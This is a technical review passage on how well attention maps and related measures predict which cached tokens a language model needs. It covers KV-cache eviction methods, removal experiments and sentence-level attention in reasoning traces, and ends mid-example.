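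Goel and colleagues tested their formula as an addition to existing eviction rules. On LongBench, it improved H2O's results by over 30%, with smaller gains for TOVA and SnapKV. H2O sums its token scores over many steps, so with H2O the formula no longer gives the exact effect on any one output. That exactness may not matter much in practice. The best results for the Llama 3 models came from combining SnapKV with a version of the formula that needs less compute because it replaces the head's output with the plain average of all cached values.

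### Comparing the measures by removing tokens

Cunningham and Cirone compared four measures in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B to find which best identifies important tokens. The first was the raw attention weight. The second multiplied that weight by the value vector's length, and the third also divided by the length of the layer's output. The fourth, the absolute contribution weight, also included alignment. For each measure, they averaged a token's score over all later positions and ranked the tokens separately in each layer.

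They then removed a growing share of the tokens and recorded the change in perplexity. If the ranking is good, removing the top-ranked tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing the bottom-ranked ones should change it little. The texts were school mathematics problems and educational web pages, cut to at most 512 tokens.

Raw attention generally did worst and contribution weights did best in both versions of the test. Including alignment improved the results most. The main exception was DeepSeek-7B on web pages, where the differences between the measures were less clear when only a few top-ranked tokens were missing. Ranking tokens by contribution weights also let Llama-3.1-8B lose more low-ranked tokens before its accuracy on multiple-choice and reading questions fell.

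The result depends on protecting attention sinks from removal. Cunningham and Cirone identified sinks by their near-perfect similarity to the marker that opens the text, and excluded them because they carry no meaning. In a separate test that allowed sinks to be removed, the models collapsed as soon as the researchers removed the tokens with the most attention. A ranking counts as better when removing its top tokens does more harm, so raw attention would look like the best measure if sinks were included. The comparison is good evidence about which content words matter, but it doesn't show which entries can be safely removed from a cache.

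Sinks also caused problems when they were ranked low. Qwen3-8B uses several sinks, and most of the measures ranked some of them as unimportant. When sinks could be removed, Qwen3-8B's predictions got worse early, while models with a single sink remained stable.

Two other features of the experiment limit what it can show about eviction. Cunningham and Cirone removed tokens by setting their projected values to zero, without rescaling the other weights, so the test leaves out the redistribution that makes losing a high-weight token so harmful. The 512-token texts are also too short to show whether the ranking holds when a fact lies tens of thousands of tokens back. Averaging over all later positions would probably rank such a fact too low if the model needs it only once.

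In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone also measured how well each factor predicts the contribution weight itself. For tokens after the first, attention alone explained 45% of the variance, so an attention map without the first column is a rough guide to contributions. Multiplying attention by length raised the explained variance to 58%, and multiplying by alignment instead raised it to 83%.

For the first token, attention explained 8% of the variance, compared with 73% for length and alignment together. On average, the token received 71% of the attention but made up 14% of the layer's output. The paper gives the same figures for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, so one set may be a copying error. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the shares were 63% and 24%.

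### Sinks that oppose the other tokens

Cunningham and Cirone found that a sink's short value vector also tends to point in a particular direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value pointed slightly against the direction that later tokens' values share. Its average cosine with those values was about −0.2, while they had a cosine of about +0.2 with one another.

In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The first token's value vector was typically 5 to 30% as long as an ordinary token's in the same head, and its median cosine similarity with the other tokens' value vectors was between −0.1 and −0.2. Ordinary tokens' value vectors had a cosine similarity with each other of about 0.1 in Llama and Mistral, and 0.4 in Gemma.

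A sink whose value points against the output has a negative contribution weight. If the first token's value in the four-token example were (−0.1, 0) instead of (0.1, 0), the output would be (0.44, 0.30). The first token would contribute −9%, and the other three would add up to 109%. Evicting the first token would then change the output by 0.93 instead of 0.82.

This opposition changes how a sink switches off a head. Let $\alpha$ be the sink's weight, $\tilde v_s$ its value and $\bar w$ the weighted average of all the other values. The head's output is $\alpha\tilde v_s+(1-\alpha)\bar w$, and its squared length is

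$$\|o\|^2=\alpha^2\|\tilde v_s\|^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\tilde v_s\cdot\bar w+(1-\alpha)^2\|\bar w\|^2$$

When $\tilde v_s$ opposes $\bar w$, the middle term is negative, and the output is shortest at some sink weight below 1. If the sink worked only by having a short value, one might expect the output to be shortest when the sink gets all the attention.

Suppose ordinary tokens' value vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, and the sink's value vector has length 0.2 and a cosine of −0.2 with each of them. If the head spreads its remaining attention evenly over many tokens, the average of their value vectors has a length of about 0.45. The output then has a length of 0.20 when the sink gets all the attention, but reaches a minimum of 0.14 when the sink gets 75%, because the sink's contribution partly cancels that of the other tokens. Cunningham and Cirone observed such a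 minimum in a head of Llama-3.1-8B. They also found that $\|\bar w\|$ and $\tilde v_s\cdot\bar w$ vary little enough within most heads for the formula to predict the output's length well.

One proposal is that the cancellation removes unwanted drift. A head gives many tokens small weights that it can't reduce to exactly zero. The values of those tokens share a direction, so their contributions add up instead of averaging out. A sink with an opposing value subtracts some of this drift.

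One experiment tested whether the sink's value affects the output by gradually shrinking it to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the value shrank. In one head, the weakest outputs also turned toward the direction shared by ordinary tokens, as the hypothesis predicts.

The rise in perplexity shows that these sinks do more than absorb surplus attention. It is weaker evidence that they matter because they oppose other tokens. The model learned to work with a nearly constant vector from the sink, so removing that vector might raise perplexity whatever its direction. Replacing the value with one of equal length that points in a different direction would be a more direct test. The results also differ from those of Fesser and colleagues in image models, where setting the value of a suppressing sink to zero had little effect.

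### From one head to the residual stream

Deleting a token from one head's cache may greatly change that head's output but have little effect on the layer's output if other heads write much larger vectors. Mai and Kim (2026), in *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, therefore make all heads share one memory budget. Their method, LaProx, scores each token by multiplying the attention it receives from recent queries by the length of its value vector after the output projection. It rescales the scores within each layer, since vectors tend to be longer in deeper layers, and keeps the highest-scoring entries across the whole model.

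With an average of 128 cache entries per head, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.2 on LongBench using LaProx and 42.3 using SnapKV, compared with 49.5 using the full cache. Mai and Kim found that pooling memory across heads could lower performance when the heads' scores weren't comparable, and Bui and colleagues found the same with trained scores. LaProx uses only vector lengths, so it doesn't account for cases where two heads write vectors that cancel each other.

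LORE-KV, a method from October 2026, applies the deletion formula after the output projection. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, score token $i$ for query $q$ in one head as

$$e_{q,i}=\Big\|W_O\,\frac{a_{q,i}}{1-a_{q,i}}\,(v_i-o_q)\Big\|^2$$

where $o_q$ is the head's output before projection. This is the squared size of the change that the deletion would make to what the head adds to the residual stream.

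Before evicting anything, LORE-KV has the model write four eight-token continuations of the prompt. It scores every prompt token with the queries from these continuations and from the last 32 prompt tokens. It then averages the scores within each group and combines the averages, giving somewhat more weight to continuations that seem reliable. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens, discards the continuations and starts the real answer with the smaller cache.

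In LORE-KV, the continuations matter more than the deletion formula, which Bilal and colleagues describe as only a minor refinement. Measuring a token's effect on the right query is apparently more important than measuring it exactly. With 128 entries per head, Mistral-7B scored 35.9 on LongBench when LORE-KV used only queries from the prompt. Using one continuation raised the score to 39.8, and using four raised it to 40.3, compared with 42.5 for the full cache.

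Results from Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, support the same conclusion. They ranked heads by how strongly each attended to a single position over a whole answer, then tried to predict this ranking from one token. Predictions from the last token of the prompt had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the whole-answer ranking, and predictions from the first token of the answer had 0.77. In programming tasks, the first token of the answer was often formatting and gave only 0.41, but the first token with content again gave 0.77. PeekKV waits for that token before scoring the cache with the projected deletion formula.

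Go and Park also note that attention sinks tend to rank high under this formula, so PeekKV needs no special rule to protect them. A score based on contribution alone would rank many sinks low and need such a rule.

LORE-KV's advantage over other methods varies widely. Its closest competitor, AnDPro, also considers the effect on the attention output but uses queries from the prompt. On LongBench, with 128 entries per head, the main version of LORE-KV beat AnDPro by 1.3 points with Mistral-7B but by only 0.05 with Llama-3.1-8B. In RULER tests with 128,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.1 with LORE-KV, 11.7 points more than with AnDPro. Writing the continuations made each request take about 1.5 to 2.8 times as long as with AnDPro.

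### Effects through later layers

All of these measures show only how much a token changes the residual stream at the output of an attention layer. The rest of the model determines whether that change affects the next word.

Suppose later layers in the four-token example use only the second coordinate of the output. The third token then supplies a third of the useful signal (0.1 of 0.30) despite a contribution weight of only 7%, while the fourth supplies none despite a weight of 14%. Contribution weights count only the output's own direction, and the deletion formula counts every direction equally. LOCOS uses the direction of the correct answer, but it too counts only direct effects.

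Later layers can also magnify a small change or cancel a large one. For example, the early feed-forward network that amplifies the first token may turn a seemingly negligible change into a very large one. Conversely, if a head loses a name from its cache, a later head may still retrieve the name and pass it on.

A deletion in one layer also changes the inputs to the next. The deletion formula treats the query and the other keys and values as fixed, which is true only in the layer where the deletion happens. In later layers, the current position's residual stream is slightly different, so the model computes a different query and caches a different key and value. LORE-KV measures changes in the residual stream, but Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for interactions between heads or layers.

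The errors can then build up as the model writes, because one changed word alters every later query. Gu and colleagues point out that an eviction damages outputs the model has yet to compute, so a score can only estimate the damage.

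## Testing a map by removing tokens

Contribution weights and the deletion formula estimate a token's effect from numbers inside one attention layer. To check such an estimate, researchers hide the token's cache entries, run the model again and measure how its later predictions change.

The second run usually reuses the text the model wrote in the first. Suppose a model has read a contract and written "Payment is due on 14 March". A researcher hides one clause of the contract, feeds the model the same sentence and records how probable each token now is. If the model wrote a new answer instead, it might diverge from the first after a few words, and the probabilities would no longer be comparable. But researchers have to let the model write freely to find out whether it reaches a different conclusion without the clause.

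When the researcher hides the token also affects what the test measures. Blocking attention to it during prefill tests whether the output depends on the token having been in the prompt, while deleting its cache entries after prefill tests only whether the output depends on those entries.

### Near and distant effects

Kai, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Aware KV Cache Compression for Long Reasoning*, define a token's Forward Influence as the average change in the model's predictions after its removal from the cache. For token $i$ and a later stretch of text from position $l$ to position $r$, it is

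$$I_{l:r}(i)=\frac{1}{r-l+1}\sum_{n=l}^{r}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_n\,\|\,p_n^{\setminus i}\big),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p_n$ is the model's probability distribution for the token at position $n$, and $p_n^{\setminus i}$ is its distribution for that position when token $i$ is removed from the cache. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical.

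For example, suppose the model gives "March" a probability of 0.9 and "May" 0.1, and removing an earlier token changes both to 0.5. The divergence between the two distributions is about 0.37. If no other prediction in a stretch of 128 tokens changes, the removed token's Forward Influence on that stretch is about 0.003. A token that shifts all 128 predictions very slightly can get the same score, so a token with a low score may still have determined one important word.

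Kai and colleagues measured Forward Influence in Llama-3.1-8B on 100 scientific articles. They scored each of the first 2,048 tokens of an article by the average attention it received from a recent window and, separately, by the model's uncertainty when predicting it, measured by the entropy of the next-token probabilities. They then took the top 1% of tokens under each score, about 20 tokens, and measured their influence on successive stretches of 128 tokens, up to about 14,000 tokens away.

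The influence of highly attended tokens fell quickly with distance. Tokens that the model had predicted with low confidence had a much stronger effect on distant text. This is probably because a model can infer a predictable word from its surroundings, whereas an unpredictable one, often a noun, adjective or verb, adds information that appears nowhere else.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention. Kai and colleagues took attention weights only from the last layer, although many retrieval heads are in earlier ones. A score based on recent queries also favours tokens that matter soon. The articles came without a question, so the result gives little evidence about facts that a model needs for a particular answer.

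Kai and colleagues combined attention and uncertainty in an eviction method called InfoKV. The best mixture gave attention a weight of 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1, and performance fell when attention counted for less. They tested the method on LongReason, a set of reasoning problems inside long texts. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned step by step with 40% of the cache, it solved 52.5% of the problems with InfoKV and 51.1% with SnapKV, compared with 54.2% with the full cache. With 20% of the cache, it solved 49.8% with InfoKV and 49.4% with SnapKV.

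### One token or many

Attention only weakly predicts the effect of a single removal. For single regions of photographs, Zhou and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation in both models they tested, Gemma-4-12B and InternVL3.5-8B, but attention explains only about 1% of the variation in effect between regions.

Attention was much better at choosing groups of regions. Zhou and colleagues hid 4, 8 or 12 of the 16 regions, choosing either the ones with the least attention or random ones. The table shows how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell:

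| Regions hidden | Gemma, least attended | Gemma, random | InternVL, least attended | InternVL, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.46 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 3.04 | 0.83 | 3.53 |
| 12 | 2.84 | 5.17 | 2.49 | 6.35 |

Hiding the least attended half of the image regions lowered Gemma's accuracy from 66% to 56%, while hiding a random half lowered it to 33%. Measurements of single regions are noisy, but much of the noise averages out over eight regions. A map can therefore be a good guide to which half of the image to discard even if it is nearly useless for comparing two regions.

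The random columns also show that the regions share information. Hiding the first four regions gave Gemma a penalty of 1.46, and hiding the whole image gave a penalty of 8.1. The last four regions hidden accounted for about 2.9 of that, twice as much as the first four. The ratio is about the same in InternVL. The first regions hidden add less to the penalty because the remaining regions still contain some of the same information.

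However, attention in these models seems to pick out generally prominent regions of an image rather than the ones a question is about. For images that came with two different questions, Zhou and colleagues compared the image tokens that an attention-based rule would keep for each question. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Depending on how many tokens the rule kept, the overlap was 0.87 to 0.95 in Gemma and 0.74 to 0.94 in InternVL, compared with an expected 0.14 to 0.60 for random sets.

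Many small attention weights can add up to a large effect. Suppose 5,000 tokens each have a weight of 0.0001 in some head. Deleting one of them hardly changes the head's output, but deleting all of them removes half of the head's attention and doubles every remaining weight. *ResKV* (2026) points out that eviction loses this combined share even when each evicted token looks negligible.

A single entry with little attention can also matter. *AvoKV-E* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removed entries one at a time from a model's written reasoning on mathematics problems. Entries whose removal did a lot of damage were 2.4 times over-represented among those with low attention and long value vectors. Some other entries received little attention at first and a lot later, so a map drawn too early would have missed them.

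Their eviction method therefore waits before it judges a new entry. It then scores the entry as

$$S_i=0.1\,p_i-0.9\,r_i+0.05\,b_i$$

where $p_i$ is recent attention, $r_i$ is the similarity of the entry's key to the nearest other key, and $b_i$ is the length of its value vector. Each is a rank between 0 and 1 among the entries up for eviction. Going from the shortest value vector to the longest changes the score by only 0.05, while going from the least to the most similar key changes it by 0.9. The method thus mostly removes entries that have a near-duplicate, and value length matters only between entries with otherwise close scores.

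### Tokens at the edges of the prompt

Removing tokens can also disrupt the model so badly that the quality of the map hardly matters. In *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, Garcia (2026) compared seven eviction rules, including H2O, SnapKV, a rule modelled on StreamingLLM and random choice. The models answered questions about documents of roughly 1,900 tokens, and the cache kept 256 of those tokens. Garcia scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct answer.

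Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.315 with everything in the cache. H2O and SnapKV reduced this to 0.038, the StreamingLLM-style rule to 0.027, and a rule that drops the least recently used token to 0.011. Garcia then protected the first 26 and last 26 tokens, 10% of the cache at each end, and changed nothing else. The score recovered to between 79% and 92% of the full-cache result, depending on the rule.

The tokens at the edges of the prompt include the markers and instructions that guide a chat model's response. In a small test on 30 texts, the first token received about 75% of the attention on the prompt, while other tokens near the edges got about 0.41 times what they would get if attention were spread evenly. These other tokens therefore look unimportant on an attention map, and an attention-based rule keeps the first token, known as the attention sink, but discards the instructions around it.

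With the edges protected, the rules differed little. In models with eight key-value heads, attention-based rules scored only 0.011 to 0.021 higher than the least-recently-used rule. Versions that chose tokens separately for each head, as Ada-KV and QUEST do by design, gained another 0.03 to 0.04. A removal test with protected edges therefore makes most maps look equally good, at least on short documents, whereas all of them would have looked equally bad without that protection.

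The collapse occurred partly because Garcia simplified the rules to run them all in one set-up. The published version of SnapKV always keeps a window at the end of the prompt, which already protects one edge. It did not collapse in the LaProx tests, even with an average of only 128 entries per head.

Protecting the edges also helps much less when the answer is far from them. Garcia hid a fact in 64,000 tokens of text and let Qwen3-4B keep 4,096 of them. The least-recently-used rule reached 39.8% of the full-cache score with protection and 34.7% without it. H2O reached only 7.8% with protection. At this length, the score depends heavily on which tokens the rule keeps from the middle of the text.

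### When the model cannot stop

A fall in accuracy after eviction seems to show that the model lost information it needed for the answer. Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EPIKV*, checked this by dividing errors into two kinds: answers that were wrong, and attempts that never produced an answer because the model was still writing at a limit of 8,192 tokens. They used two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 495 mathematics problems. These are the results with 1,024 tokens in the cache:

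| Eviction rule | Llama, never finished | Llama, wrong answer | Qwen, never finished | Qwen, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full cache) | 89 | 60 | 55 | 49 |
| RaaS | 87 | 62 | 99 | 50 |
| H2O | 97 | 68 | 124 | 48 |
| EpiKV without recent queries | 122 | 60 | 93 | 52 |
| EpiKV | 91 | 56 | 73 | 50 |
| ThinKV | 158 | 143 | 191 | 153 |

For most eviction rules, nearly all the lost accuracy came from attempts that never finished. In Qwen, for example, H2O added 69 unfinished attempts and no wrong answers. The exception is ThinKV, which keeps different numbers of tokens for different kinds of reasoning. In Llama, it added more wrong answers than unfinished attempts.

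Most unfinished attempts get stuck repeating the same text. One problem asks for the smallest multiple of 30 written only with the digits 0 and 2. Under one eviction rule, Llama found the correct answer, 2220, then wrote "which is 2220" 279 times and filled the remaining space with the digit 2. The model had not lost the information it needed to solve the problem. Doubling the length limit hardly changed accuracy, so most of these attempts would not have finished with more space.

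Whether the model stops depends on which tokens the cache holds. The version of EpiKV in the fourth row ranks each token once, by how sharply the residual stream changes when the model writes it. This version left part of the cache unused, and filling that space with the next-best tokens by the same fixed score usually made more attempts loop. The full version ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the eight latest queries, and fills the space with the next-best tokens by that ranking. Unfinished attempts fell from 122 to 91 in Llama and from 93 to 73 in Qwen, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. So recent attention identifies tokens the model is using, even if it poorly predicts which tokens will matter thousands of tokens later.

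Total accuracy can hide these changes and make it seem that no important tokens were removed. RaaS, which keeps tokens that recent queries attend to, made 149 errors with Llama, the same number as the full cache. But each solved 42 problems that the other missed, and in about three quarters of these cases the run that failed had looped.

An earlier explanation attributed the loops to eviction deleting a few entries with unusually large value vectors. Kolawole and Smith protected those entries, but the number of loops and the accuracy did not change. Both of their models were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and both always generated the most probable next token. Random sampling might break some loops, so the proportions may differ in ordinary use.

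### How removal can mislead

Redundancy is the simplest problem. Suppose a contract states the payment date twice, and the model answers correctly as long as it can attend to either copy. Hiding either copy alone doesn't change the answer, so each looks dispensable, but hiding both leaves the model without the date.

The opposite happens when an answer needs two facts together. Hiding either one ruins the answer, so each gets credit for the whole effect, and the two scores add up to twice the effect of hiding both. An eviction rule that keeps only one of the facts wastes the space that fact takes up. Zhang and colleagues list breaking up related evidence as one of three ways a selection rule can fail, along with missing the evidence and favouring tokens that do not affect the output.

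Hiding random groups partly solves the problem of copies. If a researcher hides each token with probability 1/2, the second copy of the date is missing half the time, and in those cases hiding the first copy ruins the answer. Its average effect is therefore 0.5. With $k$ copies, the average effect of each is

$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k-1}$$

which is only about 0.002 for ten copies. When the answer needs two different facts, the average effect of each is also 0.5, because hiding one matters only while the other is present. The averages are thus the same whether one of the two passages is enough or both are necessary. To find out which, the researcher has to compare the effect of hiding both with the effects of hiding each.

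The rest of the model can also compensate for a removal, as later heads probably did in the "Aunt Sally" experiment when the researchers let those heads' attention change. Freezing the other heads shows what a component did in the original run, which may be needed to explain a past answer. Leaving them free shows what the model can do without the component. An eviction policy should be tested this way, since nothing is frozen when the model runs normally.

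Removing tokens also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and part of the damage may come from this rather than from the loss of the tokens' content. For example, after deleting tokens, a system can either keep the remaining tokens' original position numbers or renumber them without gaps. With 512 tokens in the cache and the original numbers, H2O solved 57% of Kolawole and Smith's problems in Llama and 53% in Qwen. With renumbering, it looped on every problem. StreamingLLM also renumbers tokens but works well, perhaps because nearly everything it keeps is one unbroken stretch of text.

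Replacing tokens with filler keeps the text the same length. To find out which parts of a model's reasoning mattered, Kolawole and Smith overwrote 32 tokens at a time, let the model answer again and checked whether the answer changed. They repeated this with four kinds of filler. With all four, large changes in the residual stream at certain middle layers identified important passages more reliably than the total attention that H2O uses. This relationship was strongest when the filler was the end-of-text marker.

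Restoring tokens tests their contribution without adding new damage. *Cache You Later* describes RepairKV, which keeps evicted entries in slower memory and puts a few of them back between turns of a conversation. Retrieval improved under several eviction rules, which is good evidence that some of the lost accuracy came from those particular entries being missing.

Finally, deleting a token's entries after prefill can understate its influence, because its content may survive in later entries, as in the KVEraser experiment. *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* (2026) reports a test, from work on a method called SAFE-KV, that restored entries instead of deleting them. The cached documents' entries did not come from a normal pass over the whole prompt. Replacing one chosen document's entries with those from a normal pass preserved only 38% of the answers that a normal pass gives. The paper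 attributes this to the documents after it, whose entries still contained nothing from the chosen one.

### Learning how much to trust each head

Plain averages of attention predict removal effects poorly, but the individual heads may contain a better signal. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced a method called AT2 that learns from removal experiments how much to rely on each head. If $Y$ is the set of positions in a generated sentence and $s$ is a passage, AT2 gives the passage the score

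$$\tau(s)=\sum_{h}\theta_h\,\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y}\sum_{i\in s}a^{(h)}_{t,i}$$

The inner sums measure the attention from head $h$ to the passage, and $\theta_h$ is that head's learned weight. If all heads had equal weights, the result would be ordinary averaged attention.

To learn the weights, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and hid a random half of each example's tokens, 32 times per example. They recorded the probability of the original sentence each time, then adjusted the weights until the scores of the remaining tokens predicted that probability as well as possible. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 weights to learn, one per attention head.

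In one example, Phi-3.5-mini read a report of an American football game and answered that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards, listing the distances of all three. Averaged attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. AT2 highlighted words related to the statement, much like a method that ran 256 removal experiments on this one text. The head with the largest learned weight attended to relevant words, while the head with the smallest attended to unrelated parts of the report.

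Across several sets of questions and summaries, AT2 consistently predicted the effects of removing tokens better than averaged attention or gradients did. It did about as well as testing many removals on each text, which takes at least 32 runs of the model to reach that quality. AT2 takes less than half the time of a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Training on general examples worked about as well as training on the task itself, so the useful heads seem fairly stable across tasks.

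*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. Its method, VSTREAM, predicts how hiding an image region would affect each part of the reasoning. The table shows average results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first column of numbers is the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects when random sets of regions are hidden. The second is the fall in log-probability after hiding the five highest-scoring regions.

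| Method | Correlation | Fall in log-probability | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP (traces relevance back through the layers) | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| VSTREAM | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores reach 0.31 probably because any positive scores predict that hiding more regions does more harm. Averaged attention does only slightly better than random scores. Attention with learned head weights matches the best of the much slower methods. The results for the other three models are similar.

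These figures seem to conflict with a result from Zhou and colleagues, who also trained a predictor on removal effects. Their predictor combined 13 signals, including attention from several layers. Its correlation with the effects of removing single regions was 0.06 to 0.07, no better than plain attention's 0.09 to 0.13. But they trained it on only 48 images and did not give it each head's attention separately. The effects of single regions are also noisier than those of groups. Kang and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples with 32 random groups each, which probably explains much of the difference.

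AT2 and VSTREAM learn from removal experiments, so they share the problems of those experiments. Both score each passage separately and add the scores, so they cannot represent two copies of a fact, or two facts that are useful only together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AT2 ignores such interactions. A large weight also shows only that a head's attention is a good predictor. The head may attend to the right passage while other heads carry the information to the answer.

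Even with better weights, an attention map can't separate evidence for the chosen token from evidence for its alternatives, because heads attend before the token is chosen. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads probably attend to evidence for both, and the attention weights are the same whichever word the sampling rule picks. Hiding the evidence for "dog" would make "cat" more likely, but that evidence could still have one of the highest weights in the attention map for the step that produced "cat".

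## How attention is spent across a long chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, so after a few thousand tokens most of the context is the model's own text. A retention map of such a context should show which earlier steps the model still uses. Single tokens are too small a unit for this, because one step takes dozens of them. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) therefore maps attention between whole sentences.

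The study used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. It covered ten mathematics problems that the model solves in 25 to 75% of attempts, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 reasoning traces average 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence.

### From token weights to sentence weights

Let $S_j$ be the set of tokens in sentence $j$ of a trace with $n$ sentences. For a single head, the weight from a later sentence $k$ to sentence $j$ is the average over all pairs of their tokens. The score of sentence $j$ is then the average over the later sentences:

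$$A_{k,j}=\frac{1}{|S_k|\,|S_j|}\sum_{t\in S_k}\sum_{i\in S_j}a_{t,i},\qquad R_j=\frac{1}{n-j-3}\sum_{k=j+4}^{n}A_{k,j}$$

The second sum starts four sentences later because tokens attend more to recent text. If it included the nearest sentences, the score would partly measure how each sentence continues the one before it, rather than which steps the model attends to much later.

Averaging attention over the tokens in a sentence favours short sentences. If a later token gives a total weight of 0.02 to a sentence of 10 tokens, the average is 0.002, but for a sentence of 40 tokens it is 0.0005. A short sentence such as "Let me check that" can therefore outscore a long calculation that gets the same total attention.

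A sentence's position also biases its score. Early sentences score higher because the steps right after them have few other sentences to attend to, while late sentences are closer to all the text that follows them. Bogdan and colleagues see no reason why these two biases should cancel. Their exploratory checks found no sign that position invalidates the results, but they correct for it only with the four-sentence gap.

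### Receiver heads

Some heads concentrate on a handful of earlier sentences. To find them, Bogdan and colleagues computed the kurtosis of each head's sentence scores, a measure of how much a few extreme values stand out from the rest:

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_j (R_j-\bar R)^4}{\Big(\frac1n\sum_j (R_j-\bar R)^2\Big)^2}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average score. The fourth power makes large deviations dominate. The kurtosis is about 98 if a head attends to only one of 100 sentences, about 8 if it attends equally to ten of them, and 1 if it attends equally to fifty. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

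Heads with high kurtosis are called receiver heads. Kurtosis ignores scale, so a head that gives the reasoning very little attention can still rank near the top. A head can also rank highly when the sentences it favours contain nothing useful, whereas the tests for retrieval heads start from a known answer.

Heads' kurtosis scores on half of the problems had a correlation of 0.67 with their scores on the other half, so whether a head is a receiver head is fairly stable across problems. The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to favour the same sentences. The average correlation between their scores for sentences was 0.60, but it was 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of this agreement is common to heads in general.

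Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences by function. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that state a plan, express doubt or return to an earlier step, or check a result. They attended little to calculations, although these make up a third of all sentences.

To test whether the model needs its receiver heads, the researchers disabled some of its 1,920 attention heads and had it solve 32 problems 16 times each. Disabling 128 receiver heads did not significantly change accuracy from the usual 64.1%. Disabling 256 reduced it to 48.8%, compared with 52.7% when they disabled other heads from the same layers. This difference became significant only when they disabled 512 heads, more than a quarter of the total. Accuracy was then 27.7% without the receiver heads and 37.3% without the other heads. This is much weaker evidence of a special role than there is for retrieval heads,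 since disabling a few dozen of those can destroy recall.

### Three measures of a sentence's importance

*Thought Anchors* uses three measures, of which attention received takes the least compute. The second, attention suppression, stops all later tokens from attending to a sentence, in every layer and head, without changing the text. It then measures how much the predictions for each later sentence change.

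The third measure, resampling, compares the final answers the model reaches with and without a given sentence. The model writes 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it. From the first group, the researchers use only continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning. The continuations from just after one sentence are reused as those from just before the next, but a trace of 144 sentences can still require over 14,000 continuations.

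The measures can disagree for good reasons. If nearly every continuation would include a certain calculation, it scores low under resampling, because the model would simply write it again. Hiding it may still do great harm, since later steps need the result. A plan can have the opposite pattern, strongly affecting what the model writes next but being of little use once the model has carried it out. Under resampling, plans and expressions of doubt had the greatest effects, while self-checking sentences, which receiver heads tend to attend to, had small ones.

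| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention received and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Attention received and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Suppression and resampling, pairs under five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The first two rows compare one score per sentence, and the last two compare effects between pairs of sentences. Attention and resampling were positively correlated in 18 of the 20 traces, so the relationship is probably real, but it is weak. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 means the two measures put about 57% of sentence pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

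Noise accounts for some of the disagreement. When the model nearly always writes a similar sentence at a given point, fewer than ten of the 100 continuations may be usable. But shared effects of position could inflate the correlations, because all three measures average over the text that comes later.

Bogdan and colleagues call the correlations between suppression and resampling substantial, given that the two measure partly different things. Correlations of this size can support claims about averages, such as that plans get more attention than calculations and also matter more, but they don't justify concluding from a dark column that a particular sentence was a turning point.

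### The base-16 example

In one trace, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first calculates 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the first zero doesn't count.

Over sentences 6 to 12, fewer and fewer continuations reach the correct answer. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of correct continuations jumps. The paper lists five alternatives the model wrote at this point. The two that led to the correct answer proposed converting the whole number. One of the three that failed began by noting that 6 is 0110, the fact that explains the answer. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has only a plan at that stage.

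The model then calculates that the number is 419,430. This lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$, so it has 19 binary digits. The model notes the conflict with its earlier count of 20, repeats the calculation, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros are not counted.

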